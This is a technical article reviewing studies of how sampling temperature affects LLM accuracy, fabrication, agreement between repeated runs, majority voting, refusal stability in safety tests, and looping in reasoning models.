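People often set the temperature to zero when they want a model to stick to the facts in a document. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested this practice on 35 open models at T = 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per setting and a total of 172 billion tokens. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, and used the company's own test method. Software generated sets of documents from a database of invented facts, which allowed automatic scoring of the answers. The sets were about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens long. Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and any specific answer to those counted as a fabrication.

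T = 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations (60%) of model, document length and hardware. The differences between temperatures were mostly small. At the shortest length, a typical model's accuracy differed by about 2 points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. Exceptions included Llama 3.1 405B, with a spread of 7.9 points across temperatures.

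Fabrication was lowest at a temperature above zero in 48 of the 90 combinations, or 53%. Roig infers that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models. But T = 0 was one of four settings, so if temperature made no difference and all four results were equally noisy, it would have the lowest fabrication only about a quarter of the time.

The results at T = 0 are probably noisier than the rest, because averaging eight nearly identical runs removes less random error than averaging eight different ones. A noisier result is more likely to be either the best or the worst of four, so chance alone could make T = 0 the best in up to about half of the cases. T = 0 had the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of cases, which is no evidence that higher temperatures help. It had the highest accuracy in 60%, which suggests a slight advantage, although the 90 combinations are not independent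 because the same models appear several times.

Roig found that temperature had a clearer effect on how often models failed to finish their answers. Some models kept generating text until they reached the length limit, usually because they had started to repeat themselves, and this happened most often at T = 0.

| Model and length of documents | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
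| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

For GLM 4.7, endless answers were 48 times more frequent at T = 0 than at T = 1. This was the largest ratio in the study, but only about one answer in 2,000 was endless at T = 1. The practical difference was greater for Llama 3.1 8B, where 12 more answers per hundred failed at T = 0. Of the ten models with the most endless output, eight improved with every increase in temperature. At 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no endless answers at any temperature.

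A moderate temperature may therefore be safer for questions about very long documents, even if T = 0 is a point or two more accurate on average. Roig tested no closed models, so the rates may not carry over to them.

### Temperature profiles

Orly and colleagues explain the flat averages using temperature profiles, which plot each question's success rate against temperature. They tested four models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-OSS 20B, on three benchmarks: programming tasks, mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about what one character in a story thinks another believes. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. For harder programming tasks they drew about 10,000 answers per temperature, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would produce only one or two successes in 1,500.

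Almost every question had either a declining accuracy profile, which starts at 1, or a peaked one, which starts at 0. A profile is peaked when the most likely token at some step leads greedy decoding to a wrong answer, and a little randomness lets the model take another path. Peak accuracy can be high or well below 1%.

A profile with a single peak can only have these shapes, because the chance of success is either 1 or 0 at T = 0 and close to 0 at very high temperatures.

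The single peak is an observation and does not follow from the softmax formula. Orly and colleagues' smooth curves cannot confirm it, because their fitting method allowed only one peak. However, they report that very few questions deviated from the pattern in the measurements, and that sampling error could explain most of these deviations. The largest model had 20 billion parameters, and the models answered the mathematics and story questions without a long chain of thought, so reasoning models may have different profiles.

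Together, the two profiles can produce a flat average. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, of which 60 share the same declining profile and 40 share the same peaked one.

| Temperature | Success on declining questions | Success on peaked questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 97% | 5% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 93% | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 88% | 16% | 59% |
| 1.3 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
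| 1.6 | 2% | 0% | 1% |

When temperature rises from T = 0 to T = 1, the model loses 7.2 correct answers on the declining questions (60 × 0.12) and gains 6.4 on the peaked ones (40 × 0.16). The average falls by only 0.8 points, although the chance of success has changed on all 100 questions. Above T = 1, the peaked questions are past their maximum, so accuracy falls on both groups. The average therefore stays nearly level up to T = 1 and then collapses, much as it did for GPT-3.5.

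How closely the gains and losses balance depends on the benchmark. At T = 0, average accuracy is the share of questions with a declining profile. If that share is 97%, only 3% of the questions can improve, and a higher temperature will probably lower the average. GLM 4.5, the most accurate model in Roig's tests at 32,000 tokens, scored 97.4% and did best at T = 0. Accuracy has more room to rise on a benchmark where greedy decoding solves few questions. A model whose average stays flat on one benchmark therefore may not stay flat on another.

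### Choosing a temperature for several attempts

The best temperature for pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts, is often higher than the best one for a single attempt, as it was for Codex. Suppose a benchmark has one easy question and one hard one. Raising the temperature from T = 0.4 to T = 1 lowers the model's success rate per attempt on the easy question from 90% to 60%, but raises it on the hard question from 0.5% to 4%.

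| Attempts | pass@k at T = 0.4 | pass@k at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 32% |
| 10 | 52% | 67% |
| 100 | 70% | 99% |

With one attempt, the better temperature is the one at which the model is more likely to solve the easy question, because it almost never solves the hard one at either setting. With 100 attempts, the model is practically certain to solve the easy question at both temperatures, so the comparison depends only on the hard one.

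Orly and colleagues turn this into a general rule by defining a question's hardness as H = −1 / ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This is the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of at least one success. A question with p = 10% has a hardness of about 9.5, and one with p = 1% has a hardness of about 100. The chance of success in k attempts is then 1 − exp(−k / H), and each further attempt adds about

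(1 / H) exp(−k / H)

to it. For a given k, this gain is largest when H = k. The model almost always solves much easier questions within k attempts and almost never solves much harder ones, whatever the temperature. With 100 attempts, the questions that matter most are those the model solves between about 0.2% and 3% of the time.

The best temperature therefore rises with the number of attempts if harder questions peak at higher temperatures. They did for all four models in Orly and colleagues' programming tests, though the trend was gentle and the analysis left out questions that peak very close to zero. On mathematics, the average peak for Mistral 7B rose from T = 0.49 for the easier questions to 0.70 for the harder ones. It also rose for two other models, but for Qwen3-8B it fell from 1.14 to 0.99. Using a higher temperature for more attempts is a reasonable default, but it can be wrong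 for a particular model and task.

Accuracy peaks at different temperatures for different questions, so a mixture of temperatures can sometimes work better than any single one. Suppose two questions have peaks far apart, each with a success rate of P at its own peak and almost zero at the other's. Both have a success rate of C at a compromise temperature in between. If half of the k attempts are made at each peak, the chance of failing on a question is (1 − P)^(k/2), or roughly exp(−kP / 2). If all of them are made at the compromise temperature, it is (1 − C)^k, or roughly exp(−kC). Splitting the attempts is therefore better only if P is more than about twice C.

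With 50 attempts and P = 4%, splitting the attempts solves each question 64% of the time. The compromise temperature solves it 78% of the time if C is 3%, but only 53% of the time if C is 1.5%. Orly and colleagues found that questions of similar hardness mostly overlap enough for a compromise to work well. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but its advantage over a single temperature chosen to suit the number of attempts was much smaller.

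Pass^k requires every attempt to succeed, so the easiest questions matter most. A model that solves a question 99% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row, while at 90% the chance is about 1 in 38,000. Because even a small drop from 100% greatly reduces this chance, a low temperature is better, except on the easy questions that greedy decoding gets wrong.

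## How much repeated runs disagree

Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they repeat a correct answer. Suppose model A always solves 90% of the questions in a test and never solves the rest, while model B has a 90% chance of solving each question. Model C lies in between: it always solves 80% of the questions and has an even chance on the other 20%. If all the questions are yes-or-no, the models compare as follows:

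| Measure | Model A | Model C | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement between two runs | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |

Accuracy does not depend on how p, the chance of solving a question, varies from question to question. The chance of two successes in a row does:

pass^2 = E[p²] = a² + Var(p)

Here a is the accuracy and Var(p) is the variance of p across questions. For a given accuracy, the variance is largest when every p is 0 or 1, as in model A, and zero when all questions have the same p, as in model B. At 90% accuracy, pass^2 can therefore range from 81% to 90%.

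Greedy decoding makes any model behave like A, apart from small hardware effects, and raising the temperature makes it more like B. If the gains and losses in Orly and colleagues' temperature profiles balance, accuracy stays the same while agreement between runs and pass^4 fall.

A stable total score doesn't prove that the answers are stable either. On a test of Q questions, the standard deviation of the score between runs is √(E[p(1 − p)] / Q). For model B, that is 3 percentage points with 100 questions but 0.3 points with 10,000, because changes on individual questions cancel out. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

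*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares agents built on two models, the weaker Luna and the stronger Sol, which diagnosed the causes of software failures in three passes over the same cases. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol than with Luna. But the share solved in some passes and not in others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so Sol's advantage was mostly that it solved the same cases every time. One agent using Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three passes, a spread wide enough to change its ranking against a rival method.

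### Agreement at different temperatures

Studies measure agreement in different ways, and the choice has a large effect on the result. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no question in 90% of runs:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that give the usual answer | 90% |
| Chance that two runs match | 82% |
| Chance that at least nine of ten runs match | 74% |
| Chance that five runs all match | 59% |

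A study that requires all five runs to give the same answer will report much less agreement than one that compares pairs of runs, even if the models behave identically.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked open models each question in MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of the MMLU exam, ten times at T = 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers matched, whether right or wrong.

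| Model | Accuracy, T = 0.3 | Accuracy, T = 1 | Consistent, T = 0.3 | Consistent, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 59.0% | 42.8% | 53% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 64.5% | 61.6% | 79% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.5% | 46.5% | 74% | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-instruct | 70.0% | 67.9% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 98% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 82.6% | 82.3% | 96% | 87% |

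Between the two temperatures, Llama-3-8B-instruct lost 3 points of accuracy and 29 points of consistency. The share of questions it consistently got right fell from 58% to 43%, and the share it consistently got wrong fell from 22% to 7%. Accuracy changed little because both groups shrank by 15 points. At T = 1, overall accuracy varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, although half the questions had no consistent answer.

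The models had to give the letter of their answer first, and the software stopped them after three tokens. Each answer therefore depended on roughly one random draw, and the softmax formula alone can explain a drop of this size. If one letter's logit is 1 higher than that of the only other likely letter, the model picks it 97% of the time at T = 0.3 and 73% of the time at T = 1. The chance that at least nine of ten answers match then falls from 96% to 20%. The larger models probably had bigger logit gaps on most questions.

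Grover compared base and instruction-tuned models that were unrelated networks. Pinhanez and colleagues tested the same networks before and after tuning, which gives better evidence that instruction tuning protects accuracy. Between T = 0.3 and T = 1, the base version of Llama-3-8B lost 16 points of accuracy, while the tuned version lost 3. For IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, the losses were 11 and 5 points. Tuning protected consistency less well, since the tuned Granite model's consistency still fell from 78% to 44%.

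Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, had models sort 1,000 descriptions of app updates into seven categories and 1,047 app reviews into nine. They ran each task three times per temperature and measured how consistent the labels were across runs.

| Model and task | T = 0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, app updates | 0.973 | 0.828 |
| Mistral Large, app reviews | 0.911 | 0.611 |
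| GPT-4.1, app updates | 0.970 | 0.968 |

A review could receive several labels, which gave runs more ways to differ and may explain the lower scores on that task. Some of the disagreement at high temperatures may come from badly formatted answers, which became more common as the temperature rose. At T = 2, the researchers excluded many outputs because the text was too garbled for them to identify a label. GPT-4.1's consistency hardly changed up to T = 1.5, so a high temperature does not always make runs disagree when the answer is only a category number.

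*LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a task that required more reasoning. Models saw a small network of who trusts whom, with a level for each link, and had to work out how far one member could trust another through intermediaries. Each chain took the level of its weakest link, so if one chain had level 2 and another had level 4, the correct answer was the range from 2 to 4. The researchers ran the task five times at each temperature and counted the questions on which the five outputs were not all identical.

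Disagreement increased with temperature, while accuracy showed no clear trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, two of the more accurate models, were also the most consistent. This link is partly mathematical, because pass^2 cannot be lower than the square of accuracy. A model with 97% accuracy must give the same answer in at least 94% of pairs of runs, whereas a less accurate model can vary much more.

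Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, tested models on true-or-false statements from the qualifying exam for European patent attorneys. They measured mode agreement, the share of runs that give the most common answer. For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, it fell from 1.00 at T = 0.3 to 0.88 and 0.87 respectively at T = 0.5. For one set of four statements, repeated runs at T = 0.5 produced the patterns TFFF, TFTF, FFTF, FTTF and FTFF, which agree only on the last statement.

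Khera and colleagues conclude that 0.3 is the best temperature and that temperatures from 0.4 to 0.6 are especially risky. Their data cannot support such precise advice, because they tested temperature by reusing a single randomly chosen question with four statements. They also report the instability at 0.5, but their method section lists the tested temperatures as 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.

In the larger studies, agreement between repeated runs usually falls as temperature rises, and it falls most in small models. Accuracy is steadier, but La Rosa found that it dropped by 17 to 38 points in 6 of 13 models between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3.

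### Different wording or a different answer?

Two runs can use different words and still give the same answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that two programs written for the same prompt may differ only in a variable's name or may use entirely different algorithms. Comparing the raw text would count both cases as disagreement. Comparing only the final answers, however, would miss explanations that contradict each other but reach the same answer.

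Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, report both the share of questions on which all runs produce identical text and the share on which all runs give the same final answer. They ran five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have removed all randomness. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task.

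How much of this variation affects the answer depends on the task. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), models answered questions about documents, and repeated runs produced different text 1% to 7% of the time. A language model rated more than 99% of the outputs as equivalent in meaning. In *LLMorpheus*, Tip, Bell and Schäfer (2025) used five models to insert deliberate faults into programs. At T = 0, the results of two CodeLlama models were mostly stable between runs, while those of Mixtral, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini varied significantly.

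*M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual ability, explains that the variation left at T = 0 comes from near-ties between two options, whereas sampling can change the output wherever the model is less than certain. Near-ties rarely affect a one-letter answer, while a long answer is more likely to change somewhere, though often only in its wording.

### Refusals that change between runs

Safety tests often send a model a list of harmful requests and record whether it refuses each one. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether one response per request is enough. He sent 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model then labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

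For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label of a single run with the most common label among all five runs at the same temperature. The two matched in 98.7% of cases at T = 0, 95.1% at T = 0.3, 92.8% at T = 0.7 and 90.3% at T = 1.

These figures somewhat overstate how often a single run matches the majority, because that run is one of the five that determine it. Suppose a model refuses a request 60% of the time and otherwise answers it. A run picked from the five would match their majority 70% of the time on average, but a new, sixth run would match it only 54% of the time. The difference is small for requests the model almost always refuses.

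Larsen also counted the requests on which the five runs did not all receive the same label:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Repeated runs disagreed most, or nearly most, at T = 1, but the average share of full answers was lowest there, at 3.0%. That average alone could make the models look safest at T = 1. Larsen suspects that the decrease came partly from less coherent responses.

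Much of the variation at T = 0 was in wording alone. Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of requests, but the labels differed on just 9.2%. The judge gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 sets of identical Qwen2.5 responses, so at least 9 of this model's 81 label changes at T = 0 came from the judge. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 identical sets.

Some labels changed only between refusal and partial answer. Across all temperatures and models, 24.9% of requests received more than one label. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, this fell to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable category, and it is less clear that the model should refuse them.

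A safety test that samples one response per request can give a fair estimate of the average refusal rate at the temperature tested, because chance errors on individual requests largely cancel out, but it is a poor guide to which requests the model handles reliably. A request that gets an unsafe response in one run out of ten will pass a single test 90% of the time. Taking the majority label across several runs can also hide such failures, since four refusals and one full answer count as a refusal. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) argues that single-response tests cannot show how often failures will occur under sustained use.

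A result at T = 0 is weak evidence of how a product will behave at T = 1. Larsen recommends one run at T = 0, three at T = 0.3 and more at higher temperatures. He found that three runs matched the five-run majority 94.8% of the time at T = 1. His data cannot show whether five runs are enough, because five runs match their own majority by definition. Larger models than the ones he tested may be more stable.

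### Majority voting

If a model's errors vary between runs, one remedy is to run it several times and take the most common answer. For language models that reason before answering, researchers call this self-consistency. It requires a temperature above zero, typically 0.7 to 1, because identical runs would all give the same answer.

For a yes-or-no question and an odd number of votes k, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as

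P_k = sum over j from (k + 1)/2 to k of C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j)

where C(k, j) again counts the ways to choose j out of k. With p = 0.8 and five votes, the chances of three, four and five right votes are 20.5%, 41.0% and 32.8%, which add up to 94%.

| Chance that one run is right | 5 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
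| 20% | 6% | 0.04% |

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) sets out the general result, which dates from the 18th century. If votes are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, adding voters raises the majority's chance of being right towards 100%. If each vote has less than a 50% chance of being right, adding voters lowers the majority's chance.

The theorem applies to each question separately, so voting can lower accuracy on some questions even when a model's average accuracy is above 50%. Five votes would raise model B from 90% to 99%. Model A would stay at 90%, because it makes the same errors every time. Model C would not improve either, because its success rate on each uncertain question is exactly 50%. Voting pushes each question's success rate towards 0 or 1, which increases agreement between runs even on questions where it lowers accuracy.

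In the study that supplies the formula, GPT-OSS-120B judged whether a coding agent's work met individual requirements. On about 80% of the requirements, a single judgement was more likely right than wrong, and with seven votes the majority was right 99.6% of the time. On the rest, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and zero with nine. The sorting method guarantees the zero, because the researchers used the same nine runs to put requirements in this group when fewer than half of their judgements were right.

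When many answers are possible, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem correctly 30% of the time and gives each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time. Out of 40 votes, the right answer gets 12 on average and each wrong one about 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a result for PaLM-540B, an early Google model, whose accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 votes.

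More votes don't improve accuracy when the most common answer is wrong, although the guide also states that they always do. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) ran two small models 64 times at T = 0.7 on 198 difficult four-option science questions and compared the chance that a single run is right with the chance that a majority vote of 64 runs is right.

| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, 64 votes | Questions on which voting hurt |
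|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

The average rose even though voting lowered the chance of success on most questions. Bahuguna counted any drop as harm, even one from 2% to zero. The largest drops were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

Runs often agreed strongly on wrong answers. On the questions where the votes agreed most, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Yet Pinhanez and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-instruct's consistent answers on MMLU-Redux were right 86% of the time at T = 1. The difference is probably due to the questions, since Llama was barely better than random guessing on Bahuguna's questions. Agreement is a more useful sign of correctness on subjects where the model usually answers correctly.

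Reasoning models may benefit less from voting. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that their wrong answers are less varied, so one wrong answer is more likely to win the vote. But they are also wrong less often, so the set of problems where this matters was 2.7 times smaller. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The paper also tested seven ways of giving confident answers more weight, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly improved on a plain majority vote.

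## What goes wrong at low temperature

Lowering the temperature makes random errors rarer, but it also reduces the randomness that can get a model out of a repetitive loop. At T = 0 (greedy decoding), some models repeat the same text until they reach the length limit. Greedy decoding also does not guarantee repeatable output, because the same prompt can give different answers depending on how busy the server is.

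### How often reasoning models loop

Early language models looped badly and many later instruction-tuned models did so much less, but the problem has returned in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per answer. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times.

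Every model looped at low temperature, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. The table gives the looping rates under greedy decoding for eight of the models. Most of the eight were made by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on answers written by another, usually larger model (the teacher).

| Model | Teacher | Looping at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
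| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | none | 4% |

The test is strict. Counting every answer that repeated a ten-token sequence at least ten times would have raised QwQ-32B's rate to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as an answer that kept using the same formula. The rates are less precise than 1,200 answers per model would suggest, because the twenty greedy answers to each problem are mostly near-copies. QwQ-32B's 4% therefore amounts to two or three problems out of 60.

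Within each family, smaller models looped more. Size is not the only factor, though, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped at 37% and QwQ-32B at 4%, with the same number of parameters. Pipis and colleagues focus most on the gap between OpenThinker3 and its teacher. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would produce the same text under greedy decoding and so loop equally often. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped about seven times as often as its teacher, so its probabilities must differ in ways that cause loops.

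Models also looped more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at T = 0.8, where loops are much rarer, and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest at T = 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hard problems and 13% of those at the easy ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They often found the answer and then looped on sentences announcing it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", and they reached that stage more often on easy problems.

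These problems also occur outside mathematics. Pipis and colleagues found the same effects of size and distillation on graduate-level science questions, and Roig found that endless answers to questions about long documents were also most common at T = 0.

### A hard step next to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues propose two causes, both starting from errors in what the model has learned. One arises when the step that would make progress is hard to learn and a step that leads nowhere, such as restating a known fact, is easy to learn.

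Suppose that in the teacher's answers, the correct next step follows 70% of the time and a restatement 30% of the time. Greedy decoding from the teacher's probabilities would always make progress. But suppose the correct step is a different one in each of five equally common situations, and the student cannot tell these situations apart. It then has to use the same probabilities in all five. If p is the share of restatements and n the number of situations, its average training loss is

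L = −p ln q_0 − ((1 − p) / n) × (ln q_1 + … + ln q_n)

where q_0 is the probability it gives to restating and q_1 to q_n are those it gives to the n possible next steps. The loss is lowest when each probability matches how often the step occurs in the training data as a whole:

q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student gives restating a probability of 0.3 and each of the five other steps 0.14, for a loss of 1.74. Lowering the restatement to 0.1 and raising the others to 0.18 would increase the loss to 1.89, so training pushes the student away from that solution. Restating is the most likely single step, although the student is still more likely to move forward than to restate. Greedy decoding picks the restatement, and picks it again if the situation afterwards looks the same.

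The restatement is the most likely option whenever n is larger than (1 − p) / p. That threshold is 2.3 in this example, so confusion among three possible next steps is enough. Real models will rarely confuse situations completely, but partial confusion shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

Applying a temperature to these six probabilities shows what it can and cannot repair:

| Temperature | Chance of restating | Average restatements before moving on | Chance that the step taken is the correct one |
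|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | never moves on | none |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 408 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 20% |

Raising the temperature ends the loop quickly, but the model still has to guess among five steps.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small network with 85 million parameters to navigate a simple maze. A single link leads from the start to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, each move went one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. Picking the right branch is hard to learn because the network has to work out where each one leads. Every later move is easy because only one link leads onwards.

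Under greedy decoding, many of the network's walks went back and forth between the start and the junction until they ran out of tokens. Only 5.5% of all walks reached the goal, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. At T = 0.2, the network turned back at the junction 6.2 times on average and reached the goal 19.8% of the time, close to the 9 times and 20% in the table. With shorter branches, the network learned to pick the right one and almost stopped looping.

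Pipis and colleagues also examined a real loop. OpenThinker3-1.5B was working on a problem about sorting pairs of letters into words and got stuck repeating that each word consists of two letters in order. The researchers cut the text off just before the final loop and had this model and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model and had GPT-5 check whether these contained an idea that would help solve the problem. At T = 0.7, 34 of the teacher's continuations did, compared with one of the student's. At T = 1, the counts were 32 and 8. As the theory predicts, the student gave too little probability to continuations that made progress, and a higher temperature closed only part of the gap with the teacher.

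### Mistakes that come back

The other proposed cause does not require a hard step. In a second version of the maze, each training walk took one of the five branches at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if it was wrong. A perfect learner would give each branch a 20% probability at every visit to the junction. The trained network came close, but small errors made some branches slightly more likely than others, and greedy decoding always picks the most likely branch, however small its lead.

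The errors tended to persist from one visit to the next, so the same branch ranked highest in 80% of consecutive visits, compared with 20% if the errors were independent. Errors that changed between visits would do little harm, because a different branch would soon rank highest. The network visited its most frequent branch 11.8 times on average, and only 44% of its greedy walks reached the goal, compared with about 99% of walks at the positive temperatures tested.

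The errors seem to persist in the network's response to the maze itself. The network may also copy its own earlier choices, which are part of its context, but copying cannot fully explain the errors, because the second most likely branch also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits and greedy decoding never picks that branch.

In a third version with ten branches, the branch that had just failed could become the most likely one. The training walks took the correct branch 50% of the time and each of four wrong ones 12.5% of the time. Suppose the network cannot tell the ten branches apart until it has tried one. After a failure, it can recognise the branch it has just tried and gives it the same 12.5% as in training. The other nine branches still look alike, so they share the remaining 87.5% equally and get 9.7% each. Greedy decoding then picks the failed branch again. Pipis and colleagues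 offer this as a possible explanation for why 15% of greedy walks reached the goal, compared with 80% at T = 1.

OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again. At T = 0.7, 19 of its 50 continuations from the first contradiction corrected the mistake, compared with all 50 of the teacher's.

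Repetition can also make a loop more likely to continue. In both of the real loops, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 100% as the repetition continued. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first maze by making one training example in a thousand a pure loop. This hardly affected the start of a walk, but once the network had gone back and forth several times, its output resembled those rare examples and it became almost certain to continue. At T = 0.2, adding these examples raised the average number of returns from 6.2 to 33.5.

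Even a better model can get stuck when it continues text that already contains a loop. Later in the divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck listing sums of three digits. When QwQ-32B continued from that point with greedy decoding, it looped in every attempt, although it had easily recovered from the earlier contradiction. A little randomness is therefore more useful before a loop is established than afterwards.

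### Why a higher temperature is a stopgap

Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it leaves the faulty probabilities in place. They show this with a version of the first maze in which the training walks sometimes included wrong branches, so the network could learn to recover from a bad guess. At T = 1, the network no longer got stuck, but it needed 67 tokens on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the token limit only 72% of the time, while the perfect learner almost always did.

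How well a higher temperature works depends on the size of the errors. In the maze with five equally likely branches, where the network's probabilities were nearly right, its walks at T = 1 were the same length as a perfect learner's. The real models look more like the harder case, since OpenThinker3's answers at high temperatures were still much longer than its teacher's, even though few of OpenThinker3's looped. The extra length could have other causes, but it is a drawback that the looping rate does not measure.

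The alternative is to change the training. When the training walks in the five-branch maze were 10 percentage points less likely to revisit a branch, the network stopped repeating itself under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. Pipis and colleagues suggest similar changes for real models, such as adding short hints to the teacher's answers at the points that the student finds hardest. They have not tested this on a real model, and two traces from one small model are limited evidence that the mechanisms in the mazes also cause real loops. Pipis and colleagues retrained the maze networks after Taehyun Kim pointed out a fault in the original training, and they reached the same main conclusions.

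### Providers' rules on temperature

Providers of reasoning models increasingly discourage low temperatures or remove the setting. Pipis and colleagues note that most providers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping, and cite the download pages of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of T = 1 for all Gemini 3 models and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning.

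Google went further with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ignore any temperature, top-p or top-k values that a developer sets. Future generations will return an error if a request includes these settings. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction to remove them. The rule covers all later Gemini releases, which should include Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026.

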